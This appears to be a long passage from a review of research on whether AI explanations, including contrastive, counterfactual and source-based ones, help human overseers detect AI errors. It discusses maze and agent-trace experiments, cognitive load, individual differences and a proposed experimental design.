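Vasconcelos and colleagues describe this model in words, but a simplified version fits on one line. Let e be the AI's error rate, V the value of a right answer, T the effort of doing the task alone and X the effort of checking the explanation, in the same units as V. Suppose that either kind of effort always leads to the right answer. Accepting the AI's answer is then worth (1 − e)V on average, and engaging is worth V minus the effort. Engaging pays when

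min(T, X) < eV

where min(T, X) is the smaller of the two efforts.

An explanation therefore changes what people do only if X is below eV and T is above it. On an easy task, T is below eV, so people check the answer with or without an explanation. If T and X are both above eV, they accept the answer either way. Vasconcelos and colleagues think earlier experiments found no benefit because T and X were both substantial and about equal. In a reading task, for example, reading the explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage.

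The formula also implies that people will put less effort into checking as AI improves. If a right answer is worth 50 cents and the AI is wrong 20% of the time, a check is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, a check is worth at most one cent. People might therefore leave a good AI's explanation unread, even if the same kind of explanation would get them to check a mediocre AI.

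To test the model, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 people, who solved mazes with a simulated AI. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was correct. The AI suggested an exit, and its accuracy was usually 80%. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The first experiment varied the size of the maze. Without explanations, people accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes (25 squares by 25) than on easy ones (10 by 10). The highlighted path made no clear difference on either, but it reduced overreliance on hard mazes (50 by 50). People's accuracy on the hard mazes also rose, so the explanation did more than make them suspicious of the AI. Because the AI was right 80% of the time, overall accuracy could rise only if any loss in accuracy on its right answers was less than a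 quarter of the gain on its wrong ones.

In the second experiment, some people received the same kind of path in the form of written directions ("left, left, up, right"). Overreliance was higher than with the highlighted path and no lower than with no explanation. The directions described a path to the suggested exit, but people had to trace it through the maze themselves.

In a third, smaller experiment, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. However, software that can colour the path correctly has already found the error, so it could reject the answer without an overseer.

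The other two experiments were about benefits. In one, 114 people solved some mazes for a bonus of one cent each and others for 50 cents, and they accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was higher. In the other, 76 people put a higher financial value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

### When a check settles the question

An AI's answer to a maze is unusually easy to check when it comes with a path. Anyone can see whether the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, and if it does, the answer is right. In 2023, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued that explanations are useful to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer like this, and that most don't. In their view, describing how the AI reached its answer isn't enough.

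A check has to be informative as well as quick. A radiologist can measure a patch's density in seconds, but the tool may have reported the density correctly and still got the diagnosis wrong.

Suppose a tool produces 100 outputs, of which 80 are right, and the reason it cites is true for 95% of the right outputs and 85% of the wrong ones. A radiologist who checks every reason and rejects every output with a false one will catch three of the 20 errors and reject four correct outputs. Of the 93 outputs that pass, 82% are right, compared with 80% before checking, so the checks help little even if they are quick. In the maze, the corresponding figures would be 100% and 0%, so a check would catch every error.

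A contrastive explanation contains fewer reasons, so an overseer has less to check, and each reason bears on the choice between fact and foil. Whether this helps depends on what those reasons point to.

### Contrasts that point to a place

Translation is a promising case because a reviewer who reads both languages can compare the two texts directly. One technique uses a model that predicts whether a sentence and its translation differ in meaning. The technique matches phrases across the two texts, removes them to see which ones account for the model's prediction, and highlights those phrases in both texts.

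Suppose the English text is "Do not take this medicine with milk" and the Spanish translation tells patients to take it with milk. Highlighting the two instructions shows the reviewer where the "not" is missing. In tests, contrastive highlights like these helped people find fine differences in meaning in human translations and critical errors in machine translations. The highlights also matched people's own explanations of the differences better than common attribution methods did.

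Both sides of this contrast are on the page, unlike those of "haemorrhage rather than calcification". It answers one of Miller's "why P but Q?" questions. The reviewer doesn't have to trust the model's verdict or imagine an alternative, and can quickly dismiss a mistaken highlight. The main danger is that a reviewer who has learned to rely on the highlights may skim the rest and miss an error the software didn't highlight.

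Counterfactual explanations are harder to check because they describe a case that doesn't exist, but they can still give an expert something to compare with the real case. In a 2023 study by Min Hun Lee and Chong Jun Chew, seven therapists and ten laypeople used an AI to assess how well stroke survivors moved. Counterfactual explanations reduced overreliance by 21% compared with explanations that highlighted important features. With both kinds of explanation, wrong outputs harmed the laypeople's performance more than the therapists'. This may be because therapists are better able to judge whether the change in movement that the AI describes would matter. The study had only 17 participants, so these findings are preliminary.

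Ana Lucic and colleagues used a related method in 2020 to explain large errors in sales forecasts. Their explanations helped people understand why the model had made these errors, but that is a different task from noticing an error nobody has pointed out.

### Evidence without an argument

If an overseer mainly needs something to check, the AI could supply evidence without an argument. In a study by Si and colleagues, for example, participants judged the claims that ChatGPT got wrong more accurately when they read Wikipedia passages than when they read ChatGPT's explanations.

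Links to sources had a similar advantage in an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). The 308 participants each answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional language model suggested answers and was wrong half the time. Participants saw its suggestion alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both an explanation and links. The sources were real and mostly accurate. The last two columns are approximate and come from the group averages.

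| What people saw | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and the difference between these two effects was statistically significant. Adding an explanation to the sources hardly changed people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′), but it made them more reluctant to reject answers, so they caught fewer errors than with sources alone.

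All the d′ values are low because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong. A negative value means people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. Seeing sources brought people only slightly above chance.

One reason is that participants usually didn't open the sources. In about three-quarters of the cases where links were available, they clicked on none, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked at all. Those who did click spent about twice as long on the question (2.1 minutes, compared with 1.1). When the AI was wrong, they were still right only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't click. People who click may differ from those who don't, so clicking may not have caused the whole difference.

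A contradiction within an explanation is even easier to check, because all the information needed is already on the screen. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants were right 30.3% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% when it was consistent. No explanation for a right answer contradicted itself, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would reject a right answer because of a contradiction in its explanation.

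So people accepted an answer that its own explanation showed to be wrong nearly 70% of the time. Checking it took one rough division, since 213 million is about half of 430 million. But participants received the same payment whatever they answered, so V was small, and the model predicts that even an easy check may not seem worth the effort.

Putting the evidence on the same screen seems to make people much more likely to read it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to consider an AI's verdicts on eight claims. The screen showed the verdict, the AI's certainty as a percentage and two boxes that opened to show the documents the AI had used. Participants could use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research. Almost two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none.

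One group also read an explanation of the verdict, a second read an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, and a third had no explanation. The uncertainty explanations cited where the claim and the documents agreed or conflicted.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 |
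| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 |

The kind of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the AI's verdicts, and discrimination was practically identical. In the two groups given explanations, 55% and 57% of people opened all the evidence, compared with 83% in the group without. The explanations may have saved people some reading without making them less accurate. People also rated both kinds as more helpful than no explanation, although neither clearly improved their decisions.

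Every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents helped. Easier claims could explain why d′ was higher than in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Asking for more research is also easier than giving a different answer, and a cautious person may ask for it without having found anything wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis by one of the researchers, reprints the same experiment, so it isn't a second test.

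Early trials of the experiment revealed a limit to the approach. Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true or false, and people often read the documents and ignored the AI. With two short documents, doing the task took little more effort than checking the verdict. The researchers had to change the question and add a time limit to make people consider the AI's answer. With hundreds of documents, an overseer would need help choosing what to read, and an AI that had misunderstood the claim might choose badly.

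Evidence can also influence people for poor reasons. Warren and colleagues removed source names from the documents, and some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign that a document was reliable. Participants also used high-certainty verdicts more often than low-certainty ones (62.6% vs. 46.5%), although the researchers had chosen the claims so that certainty was unrelated to correctness.

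### Checking an agent's work

An AI agent's answers take more work to check, because one answer can depend on dozens of actions. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, using Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. Magentic-UI leaves a trace, a log of its actions with summaries and screenshots.

In the first of three studies, 12 people gave the agent tasks and tried to make sure it did them correctly. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and used an estimate. Only three people noticed, and none of them found the correct answer. Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive.

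The second study tried three ways to summarise the trace: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with citations, and a specification listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Its 12 participants, some of whom had also taken part in the first study, identified 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. Participants used each design on different tasks, so the designs may not account for these differences. When participants accepted a wrong answer, the reason they gave most often was that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes it easy to see that a plan is sensible, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still take the wrong number from a page.

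For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the specification. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the user to the relevant part of the trace, with the important words and images highlighted. Twelve new participants each checked four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace, and half the answers were wrong. The first two rows of the table are calculated from the published averages.

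| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers accepted (of 24) | 22 | 24 |
| Average time when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.1 | 4.7 |

People found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, though in such a small study this could be due to chance. They didn't find more errors, and they became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. With the ordinary trace, people were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so low confidence was a useful warning. With the new interface, they were about equally sure of both. An organisation that sent only the doubtful cases to a second reviewer would lose much of that warning.

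The hypothesis about effort needs refinement to account for this. The new interface made it easier to look things up, but reading its checklists was easier still. The researchers wrote these checklists by hand, with a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's trace recorded as met, even when the trace was wrong. Reading the ticks felt like checking the agent's work, but overseers were only seeing the agent's own account of it.

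Participants also tended to check whatever was easiest to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Some mistakes leave nothing in the trace to check, such as when the agent never opens the website with the right information. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest showing what the agent looked for and didn't find, along with the alternatives it passed over. Participants in the second study had asked for this, and several praised the list of assumptions because it hinted at other ways to do the task. An entry such as "assumed that the family doesn't live in Washington State" is close to a contrastive explanation, because it names a choice the agent made and implies the alternative. The user can check it without reading the trace.

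### Showing how the system reached its answer

More detail about an AI's reasoning can also change how often people agree with the AI without helping them find its mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable or too high. Each person saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time.

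The advice came from GPT-5.1, which assessed each car three times: from the photographs alone, from the specifications alone, and from both together. Everyone saw the overall assessment. Some also saw the two separate assessments, some also saw written explanations, and some saw both. The d′ and c values are again approximate.

| What people saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ | c |
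|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 68% | 44% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| With separate assessments | 72% | 36% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| With both | 77% | 35% | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Overall accuracy rose from 61.8% in the first group to 66.9% in the last, almost entirely because people accepted more of the advice, whether it was right or wrong. The AI was right three times out of four, so more agreement meant more correct decisions. Accepting all of its advice would have given 75% accuracy, well above all four groups. If the AI had been less reliable than its users, the same displays could have lowered accuracy.

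The effect of the separate assessments depended on whether they agreed. When the photographs and the specifications led to the same conclusion, showing participants this raised their acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% but cut their rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Participants apparently took the agreement as confirmation. But the researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the assessments agreed. Both assessments also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake in both.

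When the assessments disagreed, people rejected 46.2% of the wrong advice without seeing the disagreement and 46.7% when they could see it, so showing it made essentially no difference. Disagreement didn't predict errors in this experiment, so it wasn't a useful clue. In a real system it might predict them, and people would then need to know that it was a warning.

Mishra and colleagues connect their results with Fok and Weld's argument. The assessments and explanations described how the system had reached its advice but gave people no evidence about the car beyond the photographs and specifications they already had. Seeing what similar cars had sold for would be more useful for checking a price. An earlier study by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that showing people how a model works can make them less likely to notice its large errors, apparently because they attend to the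 model instead of the case.

The written explanations also did not contrast the assessments. Each one supported a single assessment, so when the photographs suggested that a price was reasonable and the specifications suggested that it was too high, nothing explained the difference. Mishra and colleagues propose explaining the conflict. For example, a buyer might read that the car looks well kept in the photographs but has covered far more miles than most cars at that price. The buyer could compare the mileage with other listings in a minute or two and use the result to decide whether to accept the advice.

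## Cognitive load and differences between overseers

Cognitive load and individual differences both affect whether people check an explanation and whether they understand what they find. If people can use a contrastive explanation only when they have attention to spare, experiments with unhurried volunteers will overstate how much it helps a radiologist with a queue of scans. An average effect near zero could also hide a benefit for some overseers and harm to others.

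### Three kinds of load

Working memory is the small store in which people hold and combine information while they think, and cognitive load is the demand a task places on it. The educational psychologist John Sweller and colleagues developed cognitive load theory to explain why some ways of teaching overwhelm students. The theory distinguishes three kinds of load:

- Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the material. To tell blood from calcium, a radiologist has to weigh density, position and swelling together.
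- Extraneous load comes from poor presentation. If the explanation and the scan are on different screens, the radiologist has to remember one while looking at the other.
- Germane load is the effort that goes into understanding, such as working out why swelling points to fresh blood.

Intrinsic load also depends on what a person already knows. A trainee may have to consider each feature separately, while an experienced radiologist recognises the combination at a glance.

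Designers should reduce extraneous load, but germane load is useful. An explanation that makes a decision feel easier may have removed either a distraction or the thinking that would have exposed an error.

Most studies of AI explanations measure cognitive load by asking people about it. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), participants rated each decision from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult). A single rating like this can't separate useful effort from wasted effort. Researchers can also time people, though a slow answer may mean either care or confusion. They can also add a second task, such as pressing a key whenever a tone sounds. Slow key presses suggest that the main task leaves little spare capacity.

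### Load, capacity and willingness

Cognitive load is easy to confuse with two personal characteristics, working-memory capacity and need for cognition. Working-memory capacity is how much someone can hold in mind at once, and need for cognition is how much someone seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking. Cau and Spano measured need for cognition with a questionnaire that asks people how well statements such as "Thinking is not my idea of fun" describe them. A radiologist with a large working-memory capacity may not bother to read an explanation, and one who enjoys effortful thinking may still be overloaded at the end of a night shift.

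Overload and unwillingness to read explanations need different remedies. Shorter explanations or fewer cases help someone who is overloaded, but they do less for someone who is unwilling. A bonus for catching errors may motivate people, but it doesn't increase their working memory.

Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed a model in which checking takes more effort when people have a heavy cognitive load or limited capacity, and people with a high need for cognition mind the effort less. But in their simplified formula, they assumed that anyone who makes the effort gets the right answer, whereas an overloaded person may try hard and still miss the error.

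### Why a contrast could lower load or raise it

A contrastive explanation usually contains fewer reasons, but it asks the reader to keep two answers in mind. A rough count shows how these effects compare. Suppose a full explanation lists n features of the case, and k of them differ between the fact and the foil. The full explanation contains n values. The contrastive one contains two values for each differing feature, one for the fact and one for the foil, so it is lighter only when

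2k < n

In Miller's arthropod program, a full explanation of "bee" lists five values. "Bee rather than fly" involves two features and therefore four values, "bee rather than beetle" six, and "bee rather than spider" ten.

People who already know what a fly looks like don't have to hold its features in mind as new information, so for them the count falls from 2k to k. This suggests a contrast could reduce cognitive load for experts while adding to it for novices. The count is crude because it gives every value equal weight, however hard it is to remember, and leaves out the effort of comparing values.

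In the exercise experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the contrastive explanation for Natalie gave one reason instead of three but introduced a second exercise. After 24 questions, participants rated how mentally demanding the task was. The ratings did not differ significantly between any of the groups, including the one without AI. The shorter text may have reduced mental demand about as much as the second exercise increased it, or a single question at the end may not have been sensitive enough to detect a difference. People who found the task more demanding didn't learn more or less from it.

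### What people like to read

Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, asked about the three kinds of load separately. They analysed answers from 698 people they had surveyed in the United States in 2022. Each person imagined receiving one of six decisions from an AI system: a refused loan, a late arrival predicted by a driving app, good or bad news about their health, or a welcome or unwelcome film recommendation. Participants then ranked six explanations of that decision.

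| Explanation | Comparison | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | None | All |
| Counterfactual | The same person with some details changed | Few |
| Contrast with another person | Someone who got the opposite outcome | Few |
| Contrast with the past | The same person when the outcome was different | Few |
| Similar case, brief | Someone who got the same outcome | Few |
| Similar case, thorough | Someone who got the same outcome | All |

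The two contrasts compare separate cases, so they answer Miller's "why P but Q?"

Participants ranked the explanations on detail, understandability, usefulness, trust and overall preference. The complete explanation came first on all five, and the brief similar case came last. People felt that the complete explanation helped them understand the decision best, even though it had a high extraneous load, meaning that they found it harder to pick out the important information in it than in most of the others.

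Preferences varied with the scenario. For the refused loan, people favoured the contrast with another applicant and the counterfactual explanation, which was about what would have got them the loan, such as having a job with a certain income. For the late arrival, the contrast with the past did about as well as the complete explanation. This contrast was that heavy snow had caused the delay, whereas the driver's usual punctual trips had taken place without snow. For the bad medical news, the contrast with another patient did about as well as the complete explanation.

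Of the 77 people who commented on comparisons, 13 wanted none, another 14 disliked being compared with other people, and 17 liked being compared with people similar to themselves. These comments are about receiving a decision about oneself, whereas a radiologist comparing two scans has no reason to feel singled out.

Germane load was the strongest predictor in a statistical model of the ratings. The more people felt an explanation had improved their understanding, the higher they ranked it. This is weak evidence about load, because two of the questions were nearly the same and their answers were bound to agree. The question about germane load asked how each explanation enhanced people's understanding of the decision, and one of the qualities it predicted was how well the explanation helped them understand the decision.

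The larger limitation is that the survey had no wrong outputs to catch. Participants judged explanations that the researchers assumed to be accurate, and they didn't have to accept or reject anything. They didn't always prefer a contrast, which weakens the claim that contrasts suit human thinking in general, but the survey didn't test which explanation would help an overseer.

In 135 comments, people favoured or disliked an explanation because of the features it cited. One person preferred an explanation that attributed the refused loan to unemployment, and wrote that no other reason mattered. An overseer who judges explanations this way will tend to approve whatever matches their existing beliefs, including mistaken ones.

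### When a decision feels easy

Cau and Spano had 288 people approve or reject eight loan applications. One group worked without AI. The others saw an AI's prediction, its confidence and its accuracy in earlier tests (83%), and most also saw one of four kinds of explanation. The AI was right about five of the eight loans. The table combines the published figures for individual loans.

| AI's prediction | Loans | People who accepted it | Difficulty (1–7) |
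|---|---|---|---|
| Right, high confidence | 2 | 88% | 3.2 |
| Right, low confidence | 3 | 57% | 3.8 |
| Wrong, high confidence | 2 | 79% | 3.4 |
| Wrong, low confidence | 1 | 72% | 3.5 |

When the AI was confident, people found the decisions significantly easier and accepted its predictions more often, even when the predictions were wrong. Overall, people accepted 77% of the wrong predictions and 69% of the right ones, so their d′ was about −0.2. With only eight loans, one or two misleading applications could account for this, but low cognitive load clearly didn't mean that people were catching errors.

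None of the explanations significantly raised accuracy in the planned analysis. An unplanned analysis was more promising for counterfactual explanations, which showed three altered versions of the application that would have reversed the prediction. These are hard to distinguish from contrastive explanations in a yes/no task like this one. Compared with the study's baseline, they widened the gap between people's acceptance of right and wrong predictions by a reported 0.98 on a log-odds scale, equivalent to an increase in d′ of roughly 0.6.

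Counterfactual explanations also made decisions feel easier when the AI was right than when it was wrong. Overseers need this pattern so that they can treat difficulty as a reason to look again. Yet people rated counterfactual explanations as harder to understand than lists of influential features, even though the counterfactual ones showed the best sign of helping people tell correct AI outputs from incorrect ones. The researchers looked at several outcomes for four kinds of explanation, so one strong result could be due to chance and needs to be tested in a new experiment.

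### Whether people read explanations at all

An explanation can't help or overload someone who doesn't read it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* reports a study in which people predicted whether university students would drop out, then predicted again after seeing an AI's suggestion and explanation. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the clearly wrong answer. Of the people who saw it, 87% didn't follow the instruction, although they had all passed an ordinary attention check. In 44.8% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation.

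The hidden instruction was a hard test because the AI had agreed with each of these people's first answers. Participants generally spent about 46% less time on their final choice when the AI agreed with them. This is a sensible way to save effort, since matching answers are more likely to be right than conflicting ones. But it also means people are least likely to read the explanation when they and the AI have made the same mistake.

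Format also affected how long people took. They took about four times as long with a written explanation as with none, three times as long with a bar chart and twice as long with highlighted data, although all three conveyed the same information.

People were right 75.1% of the time when they made their final choice in under two seconds, but only 66.8% when they took more than 20. They were both faster and more likely to be right when the AI agreed with them, which could explain this difference even if reading didn't make them less accurate. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestions, but they could have done as well by copying every suggestion, since the AI was right 73% of the time.

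These participants had no time limit, so people skip explanations even when they aren't rushed. Under time pressure they would probably skip more, starting with explanations that seem to confirm their first impression. A short contrast might then help more than a long list of reasons, because people would finish reading it.

Ahn and Alikhani's survey offers weak support for this. Participants who imagined the driving app scenario felt they had less opportunity to weigh the information, and they ranked one of the short contrasts about as highly as the complete explanation. But the scenarios also differed in subject, and no participant was short of time. To test how time pressure affects error detection, researchers would have to give some people less time than others for the same cases.

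### Need for cognition

The evidence is inconsistent on whether people with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy thinking, get more from explanations. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) studied decisions about nutrition, such as how to change a meal's ingredients to reduce its carbohydrates. They tested "cognitive forcing", which makes people do something before they can use the AI's help, such as give their own answer or ask to see the suggestion. It reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people liked it less. Its benefit also depended on people's need for cognition. Those high in the trait found the task less demanding and generally did better on it.

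Later experiments mostly found no such differences. In the exercise experiment, people high and low in need for cognition learned roughly equally well from every kind of explanation. For example, after seeing contrasts with a predicted foil, the two groups scored 0.49 and 0.47 without AI.

Cau and Spano found no significant difference in accuracy or perceived difficulty in the loan task. Their estimate is consistent with a difference in accuracy of at most about six percentage points. However, people could have differed in how readily they rejected the AI's predictions even if overall accuracy was similar.

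In the group of the exercise experiment that answered first, later scores didn't depend on need for cognition (0.43 and 0.41). This doesn't neatly fit one possible explanation, that the trait matters mainly when a design forces people to think. Cau and Spano suggest instead that the loan task was so complex and unfamiliar that enjoying thinking didn't help much. They report that Vasconcelos and colleagues gave a similar reason for finding no effect of the trait on hard mazes.

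Need for cognition may even work in the opposite direction. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reanalysed data from the loan task and a similar task about job applicants. It compared explanations that listed the features behind a single prediction with explanations that described the model's general rules, in cases where the AI was wrong and had low confidence. Listing the features reduced overreliance among people low in need for cognition but increased it among people high in the trait.

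The researchers suggest that keen thinkers engaged more deeply with the features and convinced themselves that the AI's answer was right. This fits the older finding that people become more confident in a claim after explaining why it might be true. But the result comes from only 133 decisions and is barely significant (p = 0.041), which is too weak to justify the researchers' proposal to give different people different explanations.

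### Open-mindedness, memory and style

Actively open-minded thinking is the readiness to weigh evidence against one's own view and consider alternatives. It differs from enjoying thought, because a person can think hard in defence of their first answer. It seems a better match than enjoyment of thought for explanations that mention an alternative.

In the exercise experiment, Buçinca and colleagues split each group into people high and low in this trait and compared their scores on the final questions, which participants answered without AI.

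| Group | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Non-contrastive | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Contrastive, random foil | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Contrastive, own answer as foil | 0.42 | 0.41 |

With the predicted foil, open-minded people scored significantly higher than less open-minded people. The less open-minded still scored slightly higher than similar people who had read non-contrastive explanations (0.42 versus 0.38), so the contrast doesn't seem to have harmed them.

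However, open-mindedness changes the effect of the explanation only if the gap between open-minded people and others is larger with one kind of explanation than with another. The gap was 0.10 with the predicted foil and 0.02 with non-contrastive explanations. These gaps differ by 0.08, with a standard error of about 0.06, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The last row of the table is also puzzling, because open-minded people had almost no advantage when the explanation argued against the answer they had just given. If they learn more because they are readier to consider evidence against their own view, their advantage should be greatest in that group. All of these scores measure learning, not error detection.

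The evidence on working-memory capacity is even less direct. In *Working memory and the need for explainable AI*, Liebherr, Gößwein and colleagues measured the capacity of 215 people by showing them three to six numbers in different boxes of a grid and asking them to recall where each had been. Participants then rated how important it was to understand an AI's decisions about skin cancer, car insurance and social media feeds. The researchers expected people with larger capacities to want explanations more, because they would have more capacity to think about them, but found no relationship. People did want explanations more for the cancer and insurance decisions than for social media.

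Working-memory capacity could still affect error detection, because people who want an explanation may not be able to use it. Liebherr and colleagues cite earlier research by Ericka Rovira and colleagues in which people with lower working-memory capacity trusted automation more. Rovira and colleagues argued that these people needed to rely on it more. If so, the overseers who most need an AI's help could also be the least able to notice its errors.

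Some people also process words more easily than pictures, or the reverse. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, studied this with 136 people who identified birds, first alone and then with an AI's advice. The AI explained its advice with either text or example images, and some of the explanations were incorrect. Incorrect explanations affected people's reliance on the AI and their performance with it, and the effect of cognitive style depended on the explanation's format. A format that someone finds hard to process adds extraneous load, which may make it harder to judge whether the explanation is true. For instance, a bird's wing pattern is easier to check against a picture than against a paragraph.

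None of these traits yet reliably predicts who will catch errors. An organisation can measure its overseers' d′ directly by mixing known errors into the outputs they review, though this would take more effort than a questionnaire.

### How to test whether load limits the benefit

It is still a hypothesis that contrastive explanations help less when people are overloaded. Buçinca et al. and Cau and Spano measured how demanding people found a task, but they didn't assign some people to a heavier load than others. A correlation between load and missed errors wouldn't show that load caused the misses, because difficult cases both feel harder and produce more mistakes. Comparing busy and quiet hospital shifts has the same problem if the patients differ too.

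A proper test would randomly vary both the explanation and the load, and would include right and wrong outputs. For example, half the participants could remember a seven-digit number while checking each output. The hypothesis predicts an interaction of explanation type, AI correctness and load, in which contrastive explanations improve people's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, but less so under heavy load. These invented results would support the hypothesis.

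| Load | Explanation | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Non-contrastive | 40% | 15% | 0.78 |
| Light | Contrastive | 60% | 15% | 1.29 |
| Heavy | Non-contrastive | 30% | 10% | 0.76 |
| Heavy | Contrastive | 33% | 11% | 0.79 |

Contrastive explanations raise d′ by about 0.5 under light load and hardly at all under heavy load. In the two non-contrastive groups, heavy load barely changes d′ and only makes people more willing to accept outputs.

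To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in this example, an experiment would need each of its four groups to judge roughly 600 wrong outputs and 600 right ones. If everyone judged ten of each, that would take about 240 people, and more in practice because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many people. A small study that found no interaction would therefore be weak evidence that none exists.

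Cognitive load could also make explanations more useful. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' study, highlighting the path through a maze reduced overreliance only on the hardest mazes, where it saved people a long search. An explanation that saves work in this way may be most useful to an overloaded overseer, who may be quickest to ignore one that adds an alternative to consider. A contrastive explanation can save work or add it, depending on how close the foil is to the fact and how well the overseer already knows the foil. The experiment should therefore include both familiar and unfamiliar foils.

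The study should also measure each participant's working-memory capacity. If overload stops people from using a contrast, participants with the smallest capacities should lose the benefit first. If people don't want to make the effort, a bonus for catching errors should restore the benefit, even while they are still remembering the number.
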